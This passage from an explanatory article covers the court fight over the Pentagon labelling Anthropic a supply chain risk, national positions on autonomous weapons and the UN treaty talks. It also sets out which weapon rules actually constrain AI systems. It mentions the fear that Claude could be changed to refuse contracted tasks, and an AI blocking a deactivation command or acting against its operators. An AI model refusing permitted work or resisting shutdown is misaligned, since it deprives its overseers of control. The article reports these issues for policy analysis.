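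The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under that law.

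The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after installation. The court still found enough risk, because the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates that change its behaviour.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. He relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a thin basis for a prediction, but they show that the September ruling may not be final. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't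 bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

#### Who should set the limit

The dispute was about who may decide whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets, and neither court had to decide whether it is. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and the Pentagon is reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier that can change a tool during a war. The June memorandum turned this concern into policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's approval.

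On the other hand, a model's maker often knows more than its customer about where the model fails, and companies can normally refuse to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe. If a customer can exclude suppliers for insisting on limits, it will probably end up with suppliers that don't. That would remove one check on a bad decision, although the directive's reviews would remain.

### Other countries and the UN talks

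China has called for a ban on some autonomous weapons, but defines them very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, acts without human intervention during the whole task, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that go beyond human expectations. Almost any weapon an armed force would want to buy falls outside this definition. For example, a drone lacks the fifth feature if its AI model's weights are frozen, so that it doesn't learn during use, and it lacks the third if it has a working abort command.

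Russia opposes a new treaty and says existing law is enough. It accepts that humans should keep control of weapons but wants each state to decide how. That position would allow the drones that reportedly select targets without an operator's approval, as long as Russia considers its choice of the search area sufficient control.

The United Kingdom said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American wording, this allows human involvement to come before the attack. The UK has also said it doesn't intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but it has resisted a new treaty.

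Ukraine's official position is that a person makes the decision to use force, but it does not specify how far in advance that decision may be made. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, told AP in 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step.

All four governments, like the American one, endorse some human role, but their wording does not rule out weapons that select targets by themselves. They differ more on whether a treaty should limit such weapons.

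States have discussed such a treaty in Geneva for more than a decade, under a UN convention that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", had urged states to agree on a binding treaty by 2026. The expert group in charge of the talks was supposed to finish its work that year and report to a conference in November. Its draft text would ban weapons that can't be used lawfully, and would limit what other autonomous weapons can target, and where and for how long they can operate.

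No such treaty was in force in early December 2026. Anything the conference adopted in November would not yet bind any state, because a new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and then only for those states. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. Willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaty against anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

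### Rules for people and limits on machines

A written rule has no effect on an AI system until somebody builds it into the equipment or trains the system to follow it. For example, the directive requires a drone to finish its attack within a set time and area. An engineer can meet this requirement with a separate timer and navigation unit that disarm the warhead outside those limits. A guidance model with no connection to that unit can't override it. If the engineer instead writes the limits into a language model's instructions, they work only as long as the model follows them.

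| Rule | Who has to follow it | Effect on the AI itself |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on time and area (US directive) | Designers and commanders | Strong, if a separate part enforces them |
| Ability to deactivate the weapon (US directive) | Designers and operators | Strong, if the link works and the AI can't block the command |
| "Appropriate" human judgment (US directive) | Designers and commanders | None, unless the weapon has to wait for a person |
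| Senior review (US directive) | Pentagon officials | None directly; officials can refuse to field the weapon |
| Controllable AI (June memorandum) | Agencies | Depends on what they build or buy |
| Limits in a supplier's contract | The customer | None |
| Refusals trained into a model | The model's maker, if it chooses to train them | Some, but the model may not refuse every time |
| The law of war and national promises | States, commanders and soldiers | None |

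Most of these rules bind only the people who build, approve or use the weapon. That is a weakness if an AI acts against its operators, since a court martial or a diplomatic protest can't deter software. But they directly address the risk that people will delegate too much. For example, requiring an officer to examine the original footage for at least a minute before approving a target would reduce rushed approvals more than any lock inside the missile.

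The rules are weakest for AI agents in command software. The directive's requirements on testing, deactivation, and limits of time and area apply to weapon systems, and the Pentagon can classify an agent that proposes targets as something other than a weapon system. If the Pentagon later lets that agent send orders to armed drones, the drones would need approval as weapons. The agent would need approval too if officials decided it was part of the weapon system, which the new directive could clarify in a sentence.
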